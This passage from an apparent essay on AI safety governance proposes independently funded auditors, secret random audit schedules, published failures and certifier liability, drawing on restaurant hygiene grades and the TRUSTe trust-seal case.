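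An AI version could collect 50 cents a year from each of ten million subscriptions and give the $5 million to an independent body, which would choose the auditors. Developers would still bear some of the cost, but they couldn't replace an auditor who found problems. The repeat measurement would be harder to copy. A second AI evaluator can check whether a company ran a promised test, deleted old conversations or used the share of computing power it reported, but can't remeasure catastrophic risk the way an inspector remeasures a chimney's emissions.

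Random audits would make continuous inspection unnecessary. Suppose an auditor visits each developer in one randomly chosen year out of four and finds missing safety work 80% of the time. That alone creates a 20% yearly chance of exposure, just below the 21% at which honesty becomes profitable in the example where exposure costs $720 million. Visiting in two randomly chosen years out of four would raise the chance to 40%. The dates must stay secret, because a company that knows when the auditor is coming can do the safety work just for the visit.

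Grades could reward work beyond the minimum, and the experiments on funds and phones suggest that some buyers would pay for better ones. But a grade has to track the real risk. Los Angeles began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998, and in 2003 Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie linked the cards to a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning. In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the data and found no evidence that the grades had reduced illness. A salmonella outbreak across southern California before the cards appeared explained the apparent improvement. If researchers can misjudge the effect of grades on something as common as food poisoning, an AI safety grade could look successful for years without lowering the risk of a disaster.

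Publishing failures would increase D, since customers can't leave over a problem they never hear about. A certifier could name every company that failed an audit or lost its certificate, along with the evidence and the company's reply. Edelman suggested that regulators collect and publish complaints about certified sites, as the US government does for airlines. Companies might respond by no longer looking for their own mistakes, so a sensible rule would punish a developer more for hiding a failure than for reporting one promptly.

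Certifiers could face penalties as well. TRUSTe's terms told users not to rely on its certifications, even though a trust seal is meant to be relied on. Edelman proposed making certifiers liable when they fall below a reasonable standard of care. Liability would make certificates more expensive, and certifiers might refuse to assess catastrophic risk. They would also have good reason to certify only what they can support, such as "An auditor the company did not choose confirmed that it ran these tests on this version in October." Unlike the phrase "responsible AI", that is a claim a rival, a journalist or a court can check.
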